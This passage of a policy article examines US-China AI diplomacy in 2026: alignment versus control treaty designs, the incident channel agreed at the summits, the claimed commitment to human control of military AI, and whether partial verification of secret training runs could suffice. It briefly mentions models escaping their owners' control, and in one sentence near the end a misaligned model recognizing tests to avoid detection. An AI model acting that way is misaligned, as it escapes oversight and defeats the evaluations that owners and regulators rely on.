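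Requiring alignment first comes closest to what people want, but deciding who judges alignment is a serious problem. A government judging its own models can approve them too easily or be sincerely mistaken, while one judging a competitor's models can hold that competitor up by never being satisfied.

It is also unclear why a rival would want proof that some models are aligned. A perfectly aligned cyberweapon does what its owner intends, so its alignment does not protect the country it attacks. Governments have more reason to agree on the narrower aim of preventing models from escaping their owners' control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a policy document China published in September explicitly covers that risk.

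### What the United States and China have agreed

Neither country has accepted anything close to these designs. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both commitments appear in China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and in a White House fact sheet.

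The two documents differ even on what to call the technology. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's list calls it AI. Berkowitz adds that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The preparatory talks also left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

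On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two countries have come to joint tests, but a country can describe its methods without letting anyone observe its tests.

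Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Thorbecke, Trump told reporters that the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

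Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this, and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Without a text, inspectors would have nothing to check compliance against.

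Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to tighten its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Would partial verification be enough?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a binding agreement. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", but thinks China's position could change if its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) also think the two countries aren't ready to slow down, but that they have plenty to discuss.

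A more basic objection is that a single violation could matter more in AI than in nuclear arms control. Ten hidden warheads would have made little difference under New START, which let each side deploy 1,550, but one secret training run might give a country a decisive lead or produce a model that nobody can control. A two-month run could also begin and end between quarterly inspections.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that earlier agreements worked without perfect verification. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Imperfect methods can also add up. If inspections, supplier records and whistleblowers each have an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret run in time, the chance that at least one of them does is

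$$1-0.6^3\approx 0.78,$$

or 78%. That is above the one-third, and even the two-thirds, that kept developers from cheating in versions of the pacing game. Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so a treaty needn't wait for perfect chips if governments are willing to admit inspectors.

This is a good argument for a treaty that limits computing, because a bigger violation needs more chips and is harder to hide. The argument is much weaker for a treaty based on alignment, because a dangerously misaligned model needn't use more chips than an aligned one. If it recognizes tests, it may also be harder to catch than a model with harmless faults.

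Governments don't need a treaty to start sharing evidence. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer, but finds that leading Chinese companies are now taking safety more seriously. Tencent, for example, published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of severe risks. American researchers can read it without any agreement between the two governments, and can test its claims where they have access to the model.
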